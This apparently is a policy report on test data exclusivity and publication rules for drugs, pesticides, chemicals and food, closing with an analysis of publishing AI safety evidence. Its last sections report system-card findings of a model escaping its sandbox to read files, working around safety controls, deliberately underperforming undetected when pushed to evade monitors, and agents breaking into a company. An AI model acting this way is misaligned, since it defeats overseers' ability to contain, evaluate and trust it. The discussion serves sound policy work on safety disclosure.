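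Even then, the FDA can withhold the data in "extraordinary circumstances", which the statute does not define. A company might argue that its data still have commercial value in countries where it has not yet won approval. Someone must also request the file, and FDA staff must review it before release. Thirty years after the act, the Congressional Research Service still described the FDA as keeping the test data in a new drug application confidential.

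Since 2007 the same clause has required the FDA to post its reviews of a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The reviews contain FDA scientists' analysis of the trials and are valuable to researchers, but they don't include the originator's full reports, and the FDA must leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

In January 2018 the FDA began a pilot program to publish parts of the trial reports for up to nine newly approved drugs, if their makers agreed. Only Janssen took part, with its drug Erleada, and the FDA ended the program in March 2020. Like any drug with a new active ingredient, Erleada had five years of exclusivity. If companies had kept trial reports secret mainly because they feared reliance, more of them should have volunteered.

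The FDA's rule for biologics, as written, is much more open. Under 21 CFR 601.51, all safety and effectiveness data become available as soon as the FDA licenses the product, except in extraordinary circumstances. In 2021 Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency used this rule to request the file on Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine. The FDA offered to release 500 pages a month, but in January 2022 a federal judge ordered it to release 55,000 a month.

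Pfizer's vaccine had been licensed only in August 2021, so the twelve-year period should keep other companies from relying on the data until August 2033. A drafter of an exclusivity rule would want this combination of publication early in the term and a continuing bar on reliance. But it took a lawsuit to get the data published, and the general practice for biologics has been much less open than the rule.

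### Publication in Europe

The EU introduced data exclusivity for medicines in 1987. The European Medicines Agency began publishing the clinical reports behind its decisions only in October 2016, under a policy it had adopted in 2014. It now releases them soon after deciding on a medicine, while exclusivity is still running. The reports are redacted, and the terms of release restrict commercial reuse.

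This change came after researchers and the European Ombudsman had pressed the agency for access. Almost thirty years of exclusivity had not brought it about, and some companies fought it. In 2013 AbbVie sued to stop the release of trial reports on its arthritis drug Humira, and dropped the case the next year after the agency agreed to redactions. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that trial reports are presumed to be confidential. A company that wants to block release must identify specific passages and explain how releasing them would harm it.

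### The argument over whether the FDA can publish

In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski (2021) argue that the FDA could publish much more without a new law. The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold confidential commercial information but does not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose such information unless the law authorizes it, and a valid FDA regulation could provide that authorization. The drug statute also bans disclosing trade secrets. That ban covers manufacturing methods and processes but, on their reading, not clinical trial results.

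They argue that the FDA should use this power because it holds evidence that doctors and independent researchers cannot get elsewhere. Journals publish only some trials, and their articles leave out most of what the full reports contain. For example, researchers from the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, obtained the full trial reports for the flu drug Tamiflu after years of requests. In 2014 they reported that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours. They also reported finding no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, a benefit that governments had cited when they stockpiled it.

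For more sensitive data, Morten and Kapczynski favor giving access to qualified researchers who agree not to use the data commercially, rather than having the FDA publish everything online. Whether publication would be a taking of the company's property is a separate constitutional question.

In 2013, well before that article appeared, the drug industry's US and European trade associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, promised to share trial data with qualified researchers who asked the companies for it, but opposed compulsory publication by regulators. They argued that publication could compromise patients' privacy, undermine public trust in regulators' decisions and help competitors, who might use the data to win approval in other countries.

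Exclusivity answers only some of the arguments for secrecy. The industry's argument about competitors is strongest for countries that have no exclusivity, or whose exclusivity ends when the data is published, as China's may. Even with exclusivity, a rival can learn from a published report how to design a trial for a similar drug. Exclusivity also doesn't address patient privacy, which regulators protect by removing details that could identify patients. The fear of second-guessing is the weakest reason for secrecy, because outside researchers are partly looking for mistaken approvals.

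### What exclusivity does to drug development and prices

Exclusivity costs patients and insurers money while it delays generics. Its benefit depends on whether companies develop drugs they would otherwise have abandoned. Both effects are hard to measure because most new drugs also have patents.

Grabowski, Long and Mortimer (2014), in *Recent trends in brand-name and generic drug competition*, studied US drugs that first faced generic competition in 2011 or 2012. These drugs had been on sale for an average of 12.9 years before generics arrived, so patents must have kept generics away from most of them long after the five-year bar on reliance had ended. A year after generics arrived, the brands had kept an average of only 16% of unit sales. The US bar probably matters most for drugs with weak patents or few years left on them.

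*Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2022) followed drug projects whose European patents were challenged during development. A company that lost its patent could expect only data exclusivity to protect its drug, and so a shorter time without competition. Gaessler and Wagner used an instrumental-variable method to try to separate the effect of losing a patent from other differences between projects. They found that a shorter expected period made a drug less likely to reach the market, especially when a large company lost its patent early. This is good evidence that companies respond to the length of protection. It does not establish how long exclusivity should last, because the study did not weigh the lost drugs against the lower prices from earlier competition.

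In a simulation published in *Health Affairs*, Goldman, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2011) estimated that extending US data exclusivity for conventional drugs from five years to twelve would lead to 228 more approvals between 2020 and 2060 and add 1.7 months to average life expectancy, but would also raise drug spending. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much extra research the added revenue would pay for and how much the resulting drugs would improve health. They are projections over several decades, and nobody has yet observed such a change.

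The drawbacks are easier to see in small countries, whose sales have little influence on global research. Jordan adopted exclusivity as part of its entry to the WTO and a trade agreement with the United States. *All Costs, No Benefits* (Oxfam, 2007) examined 103 medicines that companies had launched there since 2001 without a Jordanian patent. At least 79% had no generic competitor, which Oxfam attributed to exclusivity. Oxfam campaigns against such rules, and some of these drugs might have had no competitor in such a small market anyway. Even so, the count is some evidence that exclusivity can keep generics out where patents do not.

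### Colchicine

Exclusivity can also reward a company far out of proportion to what its tests cost. Colchicine is an ancient gout remedy that US companies sold for decades without FDA approval because it predated the modern approval system. The FDA wanted makers of such drugs to test them, and URL Pharma tested colchicine. *Incentives for Drug Development* (Kesselheim and Solomon, 2010), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes the case.

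URL's main gout trial lasted one week and had 185 patients. It showed that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose and caused fewer side effects. Other URL studies clarified dangerous interactions with common medicines. The FDA approved URL's version, Colcrys, in 2009 and gave the company three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks and seven years for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease.

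The price of colchicine rose more than fiftyfold, from 9 cents to $4.85 a pill. Kesselheim and Solomon noted that state Medicaid programs, which insure people with low incomes, had spent about $1 million on the drug in 2007. They estimated the new price could add up to $50 million a year.

Exclusivity alone did not raise the price. It kept new generics from relying on URL's trials, but the older unapproved versions were still on sale at first. URL sued some of their makers, and in 2010 the FDA ordered the remaining companies to stop selling them. Exclusivity then delayed the approved generics that could have replaced the unapproved versions.

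The public did get useful safety information from the trials. However, the law gave URL a fixed number of years of protection regardless of what the trials cost, and the drug's existing sales determined how much that protection was worth. Congress could have limited the reward by linking the length of protection to the company's testing costs, or by letting other manufacturers rely on the trials if they paid a share of those costs.

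## Publishing the data and controlling its reuse: pesticides, chemicals and food

The Hatch-Waxman Act gave drug companies exclusivity but left most of their trial data secret. Six years earlier, US officials had proposed linking exclusivity to public disclosure. In July 1978 an interagency subcommittee on trade secrets circulated a draft paper, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Trade Secret Protection for Health, Safety or Efficacy Data* (1978), on how much of the safety data that companies must file with federal agencies should be public. Congress took a similar approach to pesticides that September, and the European Union now does something close to it for food.

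### The 1978 plan

The subcommittee considered four options:

- no disclosure of the data;
- disclosure of summaries;
- full disclosure;
- full disclosure, with compensation or other limits on how anyone may use the data.

It rejected secrecy because secrecy prevents people exposed to a chemical from judging its dangers or taking part in decisions about it. It rejected summaries because they vary greatly in detail and outside scientists cannot check a study's methods or conclusions without the underlying data. Where the data help a company win approval for a product, it preferred full disclosure with limits on how competitors could use the data. In other settings, it recommended full disclosure as soon as the agency received the data.

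The subcommittee called the arguments for public access "severable" from those for rewarding companies that develop new chemicals. It thought that limits on competitive use could protect the companies' investment and would probably make secrecy unnecessary where the only or main value of the data was to keep out a competitor that had not produced any. It recognized that data can also be valuable in other ways, for example by showing rivals where a company's research is heading.

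The subcommittee wanted agencies to release the data after the company had filed them in final form but before the product was approved. Earlier release might expose incomplete results, and later release would shut the public out of the decision. As the only exception to the limits on use, the subcommittee wanted anyone to be able to freely use data that showed a substantial hazard.

It was less definite about which limits would work best. One passage favors a period of exclusive use for the first company, while another calls compensation the most promising approach, despite the work it would create for agencies.

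The paper cites the Drug Regulation Reform bill, then before Congress, as an example of exclusive use. When a company applied for approval of a new drug, the bill would have made a summary of the company's evidence public. People who wanted to take part in a hearing and showed they had no commercial purpose and would keep the data secure could have read the full data but not copied them. After approval, the public would have received a full report of every investigation, including data the company considered irrelevant. For five years, no other company could have relied on the published data without the first company's permission.

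Congress did not pass the bill. In 1984, it gave new drugs a five-year exclusivity period but did not include this duty to publish at approval.

In *The Trade Secret Status of Health and Safety Testing Information*, the law professors McGarity and Shapiro (1980) reached much the same conclusion as the drug bill's drafters. According to a summary in the Cato Institute's *Trade Secrets and Disclosure*, they wanted Congress to make all test data public and to bar agencies from relying on a company's data to approve competitors' products during a fixed lead time. Congress, the agencies or a partly independent body could set the length. Manufacturers would have to prove how much time they needed, because only they had the figures on costs and profits.

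McGarity and Shapiro also considered compensation, which would let competitors enter sooner. They found it attractive in principle but expensive to administer, because someone would have to decide which studies count, measure what they cost, and divide that cost among several later applicants. US pesticide law combines a fixed lead time with compensation, so it gives some evidence of how expensive compensation is to administer.

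### How pesticide law protects data

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. Congress amended the act three times in the 1970s to settle when EPA could use one company's data to register another company's product.

The 1972 version let EPA rely on one company's data for a later applicant who offered reasonable compensation, but barred it from relying on trade secrets, which the law did not define. Companies labeled their safety studies trade secrets, and EPA had to set the price for the rest whenever two companies disagreed. The companies took EPA's decisions to court. *Constitutional Challenges to FIFRA's Use and Disclosure Safeguards Yield Mixed Results* (1981), a comment in a law journal, reports that the registration of new pesticides "simply ground to a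 halt". An amendment in 1975 clarified which older data the rules covered but did not fix the main problems.

In 1978 Congress removed the trade secret exception, fixed the length of protection, and gave arbitrators the job of setting prices. The EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* describes the resulting rules. For ten years after EPA first registers a product with a new active ingredient, no other applicant may rely on the supporting data without the originator's permission. This protection, called "exclusive use" in the act, is a form of test data exclusivity. For 15 years after a company submits a study, other applicants may rely on it only if they have offered to pay. After both periods end, anyone may rely on the study free of charge.

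More data qualifies for compensation than for exclusivity. For example, a company that files a new study to keep an old pesticide on the market can charge later applicants who rely on the study, but it usually cannot stop them from doing so.

### One study from filing to payment

Suppose company A, the originator in the weedkiller example, files a two-year rat feeding study that cost $3 million, and EPA takes two years to register the product.

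| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | A files the study; the 15 years of compensation begin |
| March 1, 2029 | EPA registers A's weedkiller; the ten years of exclusive use begin |
| March 1, 2039 | Exclusive use ends |
| June 1, 2039 | Company B offers to pay A and applies to sell the same chemical |
| August 30, 2039 | If A and B have not agreed on a price, either may start arbitration |
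| March 1, 2042 | Compensation ends; new applicants may rely on the study for free |

B must show how it meets each of EPA's data requirements. For the feeding study, it can submit its own or cite A's. It could instead cite everything relevant in EPA's files, which would avoid having to match studies to requirements but could leave it owing money to more companies. B tells A it is applying, names its product and the active ingredients, and offers to pay. It then certifies to EPA that it has made the offer.

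The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained in *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle* (1980) that EPA goes back to the originator's data to check that the competitor's product is safe and effective. EPA does not send the study to B. It can register B's weedkiller before the two companies have agreed on a price, so A cannot delay B by bargaining slowly.

The arbitration takes place under the rules of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that helps settle disputes. The arbitrator's decision is binding, and a court can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. A and B split the arbitrator's fee equally. If B refuses to take part or to pay the award, A can petition EPA to cancel B's registration. If A refuses to take part, it loses its right to payment.

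Suppose the arbitrator makes B pay half the cost of the study, $1.5 million. In 2041 a third company, C, applies and pays A and B $500,000 each. Each of the three has then paid a net $1 million for the study. A fourth company that waits until March 2042 to apply pays nothing.

The exclusivity period starts at registration but the compensation period starts at filing, so A has only three years to collect payments. A faster review would have given it longer. If A files another study in 2035 to support a new use of its weedkiller, exclusivity for that study still ends in 2039, but A can demand payment for it until 2050.

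A can also earn up to three more years of exclusivity by registering its product for minor uses, such as crops too small to repay the cost of testing. It gets one year for every three such uses that EPA registers within seven years of the original registration. If A earned all three years, its exclusivity would last until March 2042. Its right to payment for the rat study would expire on the same day, so A would never receive any payment for it.

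### The price of reliance

FIFRA gives arbitrators no formula for setting the price of data. In 1977, when EPA still set the price, it proposed a rule listing factors it might consider. According to Boyd (1986) in *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations*, these included the cost of producing the data, the cost of repeating the tests, the effect on pesticide research, the likely profits from sales, the later applicant's ability to pay, and how much of its investment the originator had already recovered. The price could vary widely depending on which factor the arbitrator stressed. A small company with a profitable rival might pay little if the arbitrator stressed ability to pay, but a lot if the arbitrator stressed incentives for research. EPA never issued the final rule, and after 1978 it left the question to arbitrators.

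In an early award in 1983, arbitrators ordered PPG Industries to pay Stauffer Chemical half the cost of Stauffer's tests, plus a royalty on PPG's sales. The first payment split the cost of testing between the two companies, while the royalty also charged PPG, the later applicant, for the commercial value of getting to market sooner.

The royalty can equal or exceed B's share of the testing costs. Suppose A spent $20 million on its whole file and B pays half, or $10 million. A 2% royalty on B's sales of $50 million a year would add another $10 million over ten years. B would then have paid as much as A spent on all the tests, and its main gain would be the years it saved by not repeating them.

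Originators defend such royalties by arguing that a later applicant avoids the risk of testing as well as the expense, because it already knows that the chemical passed and that customers want it. Later applicants reply that the act requires payment for data, and that a royalty gives the originator part of the profits from another company's product. Companies have also disputed whether to divide costs equally or by market share, and whether to add interest, inflation or a premium for risk. There are almost no appeals, which shortens the disputes but also means that courts have not settled on one formula.

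Boyd proposed fixing the formula in advance. Each company that relies on a study would pay an equal share of the study's cost, which is why A, B and C each paid $1 million in the example. If *n* companies now sell the product, the newest pays each of the others 1/[*n*(*n* − 1)] of the cost. The originator would file its costs along with the data, so a later applicant could estimate what it would owe before applying. Small companies might find an equal share too expensive, but Boyd points out that they would pay at most half of what the tests would have cost them.

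He also opposed the ten years of exclusive use. He argued that exclusivity rewards a company for being first to run standard tests, whether or not its product is inventive, and lets it charge monopoly prices unrelated to what the tests cost. It also leads competitors to repeat the same tests if they are unwilling to wait for the exclusivity to end. McGarity and Shapiro preferred exclusivity because no one has to calculate a price. Boyd's formula answers part of their objection, but companies would still disagree over which studies and expenses to count.

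How much exclusivity limits competition depends largely on patents. Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the 1978 bill in the Senate, argued that Congress had largely neutralized the anticompetitive effects of exclusivity because it covered only new ingredients, most of which companies could patent, and generally ended before the patent did. Boyd cites estimates that the average pesticide then had about twelve years of patent protection left when it reached the market, two more than the exclusive-use period. For a product with no patent, though, the ten years of exclusive use could keep out every competitor that could not afford its own tests.

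### What EPA releases, and to whom

Section 10 of FIFRA requires EPA to disclose health and safety data on any pesticide it has registered. From March 2029, a member of the public can therefore request A's rat study, even though A still has ten years of exclusivity left. Neither of the main US routes for new drugs provides this combination of disclosure and exclusivity in practice.

Three kinds of information normally stay confidential: details of the manufacturing and quality control processes, the identity and amounts of inert ingredients (those other than the one that kills the pest), and methods of testing for those ingredients. EPA can disclose them where necessary to protect health or the environment. Under section 10, as published in GovInfo's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, an applicant may mark anything in its file that it considers a trade secret or confidential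 business information. Marking a safety study does not keep it secret, however, because Congress decided in 1978 that such studies must be available whatever their commercial value.

Section 10 also provides that anyone who uses disclosed data to register a pesticide remains bound by the rules on exclusivity and compensation. This clause matters to drafters because EPA lets applicants cite articles in the public literature without permission or payment. If a study counted as public literature once EPA released it, publication would end the protection that was supposed to make publication acceptable.

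Section 10(g) of FIFRA, quoted in part by FindLaw, also limits reuse. EPA may not knowingly disclose a company's submission to employees or agents of foreign or multinational pesticide producers unless the company consents. According to the EPA's *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status*, Congress wanted to stop competitors from using the data to obtain registrations abroad, where FIFRA's exclusivity does not apply.

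Anyone who asks for a study must therefore sign a statement that they do not work for such a producer and will not pass the data to one. A false statement can be a federal offense. EPA records who receives the data and tells the originator whom each recipient represents, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §136h*. A purely domestic producer can get the study, but it needs A's permission to rely on it before 2039 and must offer to pay after that.

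These conditions make the data much less public than they would be on a web page. EPA can give a copy to a toxicologist who signs the form, but it could not post the study online without also disclosing it to foreign producers. The toxicologist could not safely post it either. Industry and public interest groups have disagreed about how much the signed promise forbids.

### Four years without much disclosure

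Four years after the 1978 rules, EPA had scarcely begun to implement section 10, according to *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data* (Safir and Davis, 1982). Pesticide companies sued, arguing that disclosure took their property without compensation, and won injunctions and agreements that kept much of the data closed while the cases continued. EPA was also slow to answer requests, and critics accused it of imposing an informal moratorium. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld most of the scheme in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*.

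The public had good reason to want the data. In the mid-1970s, federal investigators found fraudulent research at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the largest private pesticide testing laboratory in the country, and EPA later found many of the laboratory's studies invalid. In 1982 the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, and the Natural Resources Defense Council complained that about 200 pesticides registered using those studies were still in use, and that nobody outside the government could examine the studies. A rule that released only a company's summary would not have exposed falsified data.

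The companies already had exclusivity in the United States, but they resisted disclosure because they feared that competitors would use the studies to win registrations abroad and learn about their research methods and plans. The law barred disclosure to foreign producers, which addressed the first fear, but the companies did not trust the bar to work. Safir and Davis call the fear of commercial misuse legitimate, though both were lawyers in private practice and their article gives no example of a competitor misusing a released study.

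In 1981 the industry proposed letting people read the data only in special rooms at EPA, and giving them summaries instead of raw data where a company wanted to keep something confidential. Unions and environmental groups objected that they could not check a study from its summary. EPA's deputy administrator warned that the plan could destroy public confidence in the agency's decisions. The plan's supporters eventually dropped it.

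The next proposal, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in August 1982, would have allowed full copies but tightened the controls. It would have extended the bar on disclosure to domestic producers and restricted further copying. An originator could have recovered three times its losses by suing anyone who willfully leaked its data for a commercial purpose, and the government could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $100,000.

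An earlier draft also dealt with know-how leakage. It would have given five years of extra protection to "innovative methods and technology" that a company had used to study a pesticide's chemistry, its residues or its breakdown in the body. During that time, only government scientists, independent scientists in the relevant field, and people reviewing the work for nonprofit groups could have seen the methods. These people could have discussed the methods with each other and with EPA, but not freely in public. The House removed this provision after critics warned that companies would use the vague term to hide ordinary environmental data. The Senate's version kept it, but Congress enacted neither version.

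### Sharing the cost of chemical tests

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals in the United States, provides for compensation but not exclusivity. EPA can order companies to test a chemical. To avoid duplicate testing, it can exempt a company whose chemical is equivalent to one that another company has already tested or is testing. The exempt company must pay the one that ran the tests a "fair and equitable" share of the cost. The act also generally denies confidential treatment to health and safety studies.

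Under TSCA, companies that cannot agree on how to split the cost of a test go to EPA, which issues a payment order that a court can review. The act requires EPA to consider each company's market share and competitive position, and EPA decided to measure market share by production volume. If company A paid $3 million for a test and makes 60% of the chemical, and company B makes the other 40%, B owes A $1.2 million.

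This works reasonably well for a chemical that several companies already sell. Boyd points out that it does not work for a company that has yet to enter the market, since its share is zero. Production volumes can also be commercially sensitive, and companies may have to reveal them to settle the price of the test data. EPA admitted that it could not put a number on competitive position.

The European Union's REACH regulation, which has applied to industrial chemicals since 2007, goes further in making companies share test data. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, normally in a joint submission with other companies that sell the same chemical. A newcomer may not repeat tests on vertebrate animals that someone else has already done for registration, and must ask the owner to share the results. It may also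 ask for the results of other tests, and the owner must then negotiate.

REACH requires the data owner and the newcomer to make every effort to divide the cost in a fair, transparent and nondiscriminatory way. A 2016 regulation requires the owner to itemize its costs and makes equal shares the default if the companies cannot agree on another method. This default is close to the equal-shares formula that Boyd proposed for the United States in 1986. If talks over existing animal tests fail, the agency can let the newcomer refer to the tests once it has paid a share of the cost, and the owner can sue in a national court for what it is owed. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary, later registrants may use it for free.

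These EU rules never allow a data owner to refuse to let competitors use its data. The EU accepted a smaller reward for the first company in exchange for fewer animal tests and lower costs for newcomers. FIFRA lets the owner refuse for ten years, and a competitor that wants to enter the market in that time has to repeat the tests on another group of rats.

REACH also controls the reuse of published material. The European Chemicals Agency posts many study results and summaries online, although companies can ask it to withhold some of them. In most cases, a registrant must lawfully possess the full study report or have permission to refer to it, so downloading a summary from the agency's website is not enough. The agency enforces this rule when it receives an application, so the study's owner does not have to find and sue companies that reuse the summary without permission.

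### Food: publication before a decision

The United States has long allowed safety data on food additives to be published without giving the company that submitted them exclusivity or compensation. The Food and Drug Administration can release the data once it proposes a regulation to allow the additive. In 1974 it justified this by saying that the data had no trade secret value and that companies often published them anyway. Any manufacturer can use the additive within the terms of the regulation. Boyd thought this unfair to the first company, which pays for all the tests, but he noted that nobody had challenged the rules in court.

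The EU took a different course in Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. It followed a public dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, in which critics complained that regulators relied on industry studies that outsiders could not read. More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative calling for a ban on glyphosate and for pesticide approvals to be based on published studies. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled decisions by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) refusing access to parts of the glyphosate studies.

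EFSA now publishes the studies supporting an application soon after authorities accept it as valid or admissible, and before giving its scientific opinion. The US subcommittee had recommended release at this stage in 1978. EFSA then asks the public whether other relevant data exist. The rules cover several kinds of product that need EU approval, including pesticides, food additives, genetically modified foods and novel foods (those that Europeans did not eat significantly before May 1997).

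A company can ask EFSA to keep specific items confidential, such as its manufacturing process, suppliers, market shares or business strategy, but it must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. EFSA decides on each request, and it can release even confidential information where urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment. Companies must also notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to leave out an unfavorable one.

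Under the regulation, publishing the data does not give explicit or implicit permission or license to use it in breach of intellectual property rights or data exclusivity rules. People must accept this in a clear undertaking or signed statement before they can access the studies.

Separate EU laws provide the exclusivity, so legislators could add a duty to publish without rewriting the rules for each product. A company can get five years of exclusivity for the data behind a novel food, and generally ten years for data behind a new pesticide or feed additive. For pesticides, however, the EU also requires companies to share tests on vertebrate animals. The 2019 regulation expressly preserves the exclusivity rules, so a company does not lose its protection when EFSA puts its study online.

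This arrangement does little to stop competitors from learning a company's know-how. They can see which tests the company chose and the results, in some cases before the company has permission to sell its product. The list of confidential items covers the product's formula and manufacturing process but leaves most of the testing program open.

### Terms of use at the medicines agencies

The European Medicines Agency uses contract terms to restrict the reuse of the clinical reports it publishes. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen. People who want to download them for academic or other noncommercial research must identify themselves. All users agree not to try to identify patients and not to use the reports to support an application to sell a medicine anywhere in the world. The pages also carry watermarks, one of the safeguards Ho suggests.

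Health Canada has published clinical information on newly reviewed drugs since 2019, and its terms likewise limit users to noncommercial purposes. Earlier, it had refused to give the researcher Peter Doshi unpublished trial reports on several vaccines and flu drugs unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 the Federal Court found this unreasonable, partly because the agreement would have kept him from discussing the data openly. A ban on commercial use still lets a scientist publish a critique, while a duty of confidentiality may prevent it.

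### Whether the limits hold

Limits on reliance are easiest to enforce in the country that publishes the data, because the regulator there already has the originator's file and can recognize the same study in a competitor's application. A competitor that breaches the limits can lose its approval. Under FIFRA, the originator has a strong reason to watch for breaches, since it can petition EPA to cancel the competitor's registration.

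Much less is known about reuse abroad. A competitor has no reason to admit that it copied a published study, and the originator may be unable to inspect the file the competitor submitted to a foreign regulator. The lack of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence either that the limits work or that misuse is a serious problem, as the industry claims.

The controls in the publishing country have gaps. EPA's form depends on honest answers, and a foreign producer could have an intermediary sign it. The European Medicines Agency can suspend a user's access, but the user keeps any report they have already downloaded. Suing a company in another country over terms that an employee accepted online would be slow and uncertain.

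The foreign regulator's rules probably matter more. If it approves copies of any product already on sale elsewhere, as Argentina did in the 1990s, a competitor does not need the published study. If it requires applicants to prove that they own the study or have the owner's permission, the published copy is of little use to a competitor. Publication is riskiest for the originator where a regulator demands complete studies but does not ask where they came from. A competitor there can save the full cost of the tests, and neither a watermark nor a signed promise prevents this unless someone at the foreign agency checks.

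## Finding out what rivals would gain from published AI safety evidence

Developers may withhold safety evidence for reasons that a bar on rivals relying on it does not address. To find out how much the bar would achieve, a drafter can ask the developer what it would still lose by publishing each item of evidence if no rival could ever cite that item to a regulator.

If the developer would lose nothing, exclusivity is enough and the regulator can publish the item. Otherwise, the drafter needs to know who would use the item and how, because guarding against a hacker takes different measures from guarding against a competitor.

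### Five reasons for withholding evidence

One reason developers keep safety evidence secret is the fear that rivals will rely on it in their own applications to a regulator. Suppose a developer runs a large set of safety tests using well-known methods. A rival could save $5.4 million by citing the results in its own application, and another $600,000 by learning how the developer organized the work. Barring the rival from relying on the results would prevent 90% of this gain. For frontier models, citing the results saves a rival nothing until some official has to approve the models. Even then, the saving would be small if one model's results proved little about another.

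These proportions can reverse if the published evidence reveals know-how. Suppose the developer invents an elicitation method, which is a technique for getting a model to perform at its best in a test. A rival could save $1.8 million by copying the technique but only $200,000 by citing the results. The bar on citing the results would then cover only 10% of the rival's potential savings.

Published evidence can also reveal what a developer's models can do and what it plans next. A rival that sees a surprisingly high score learns that a problem is solvable and may move staff onto it. Barring rivals from relying on the evidence doesn't prevent this. But such information loses much of its value once the model is on sale, so delaying publication until release can protect most of that value. Developers also disclose this information voluntarily when it benefits them. Before releasing its Astra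 model, OpenAI announced that the model would be available soon and that a group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

Some evidence would help attackers, and a bar on reliance does not stop them. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), Hall, Mundahl and Park accept that hiding a system's design can slow an attacker down, but they warn against making it the main protection, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the system's maker and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it. An AI developer could likewise delay publishing evidence of a weakness in its safeguards. Delay does not help with a transcript that contains accurate advice on making a weapon, because fixing the system would not make the advice any less dangerous.

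The last reason for secrecy is to avoid embarrassment or legal liability, and a bar on reliance does not remove it. Trade secret law isn't meant to protect against these harms either, because they come from critics and plaintiffs rather than competitors. For companies that claim a trade secret anyway, Hattingh proposes that developers submit their redactions, with reasons, to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer. With that power, the attorney general could ask how a rival would use a redacted page, and order its publication if the developer had no good answer.

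### What two developers published in September 2026

Developers already publish a good deal of safety evidence without exclusivity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later.

Both developers published unflattering results. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it should not have been able to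 reach. Anthropic's own monitoring found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

OpenAI disclosed that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

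The developers wrote much less about how they had built the models. Anthropic described its training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. OpenAI covered data and training in a few general paragraphs. It credited Astra's resistance to misuse partly to new training techniques. Its section on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) gave success rates but not the prompts. Anthropic referred readers to a risk report from August, published with redactions, for more of its reasoning about misalignment.

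Developers are this open partly because of the law. Anthropic, for example, maintains a compliance framework for California's transparency act and the EU's Code of Practice. Even so, a government that offered exclusivity in return for headline results would get only what developers already publish. In exchange for exclusivity, it should expect at least some of the material they have held back.

### The diagnosis applied to seven items

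The table applies the drafter's question to seven common items. The last two columns are judgments about typical cases, so they may not fit a developer with an unusual reason for secrecy.

| Item | What the 2026 cards contain | What a developer could still lose under a bar on reliance | Would the bar be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline evaluation results | Scores and risk judgments, including poor ones | Reputation; some news of capabilities | Usually, but developers already publish them |
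| Test questions | Anthropic printed its questions about the model's welfare; OpenAI left its attack prompts out of its jailbreak results | The test's future usefulness; safety, if the questions help attackers | No |
| Elicitation methods | Anthropic disclosed that it tests a version without safeguards; OpenAI named its automated attacker, GPT-Red | Know-how; safety, if the methods help attackers | No |
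| Safeguard designs | Outlines of classifiers, monitoring and access controls | Safety, until the developer fixes any weakness; some know-how | No |
| Training details | General descriptions | Know-how; news of research plans | No |
| Incident records | Anthropic reported the sandbox incident; OpenAI described controls it added after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Reputation; lawsuits; safety, until a fix | No, though rivals would gain little commercially |
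| The safety argument | Main conclusions and some reasoning | Reputation; sensitive details quoted in the argument | Partly, if the developer can remove those details |

Exclusivity would help most with the complete data behind the headline results of expensive tests that use familiar methods. For example, Anthropic included human-run evaluations among its tests of biological and chemical risk. As in clinical trials, recruiting and supervising people for such tests can cost more than designing them. The developer would still have to remove any dangerous instructions before publishing the data.

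A document often contains several of these items. A safety argument might cite a routine test, describe an original elicitation method and explain exactly when a safeguard fails. The drafter should apply the diagnosis to each passage separately. Otherwise the developer could use one sensitive paragraph to justify withholding the whole argument.

### Test questions lose their value when published

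A completed drug trial stays valid after publication, but an AI test is valid only for models that have not already seen its questions and answers. Developers train their models on text from the public web (Anthropic collects it with a program called ClaudeBot), so questions published this year can end up in the training data for next year's models, a problem researchers call test contamination.

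Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can solve 40% of them. Fifty of the questions then leak into its training data with their answers, and the model memorizes them. It now gets all 50 right, plus 40% of the other 150, which makes 110 correct answers. Its score has risen from 40% to 55%, though the model is no more capable than before.

Contamination can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the test. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, a contaminated model may seem more dangerous than it is. If it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, a contaminated model may seem safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse the published requests but still comply with slightly different ones. The second error is worse for the public because it can hide a real weakness.

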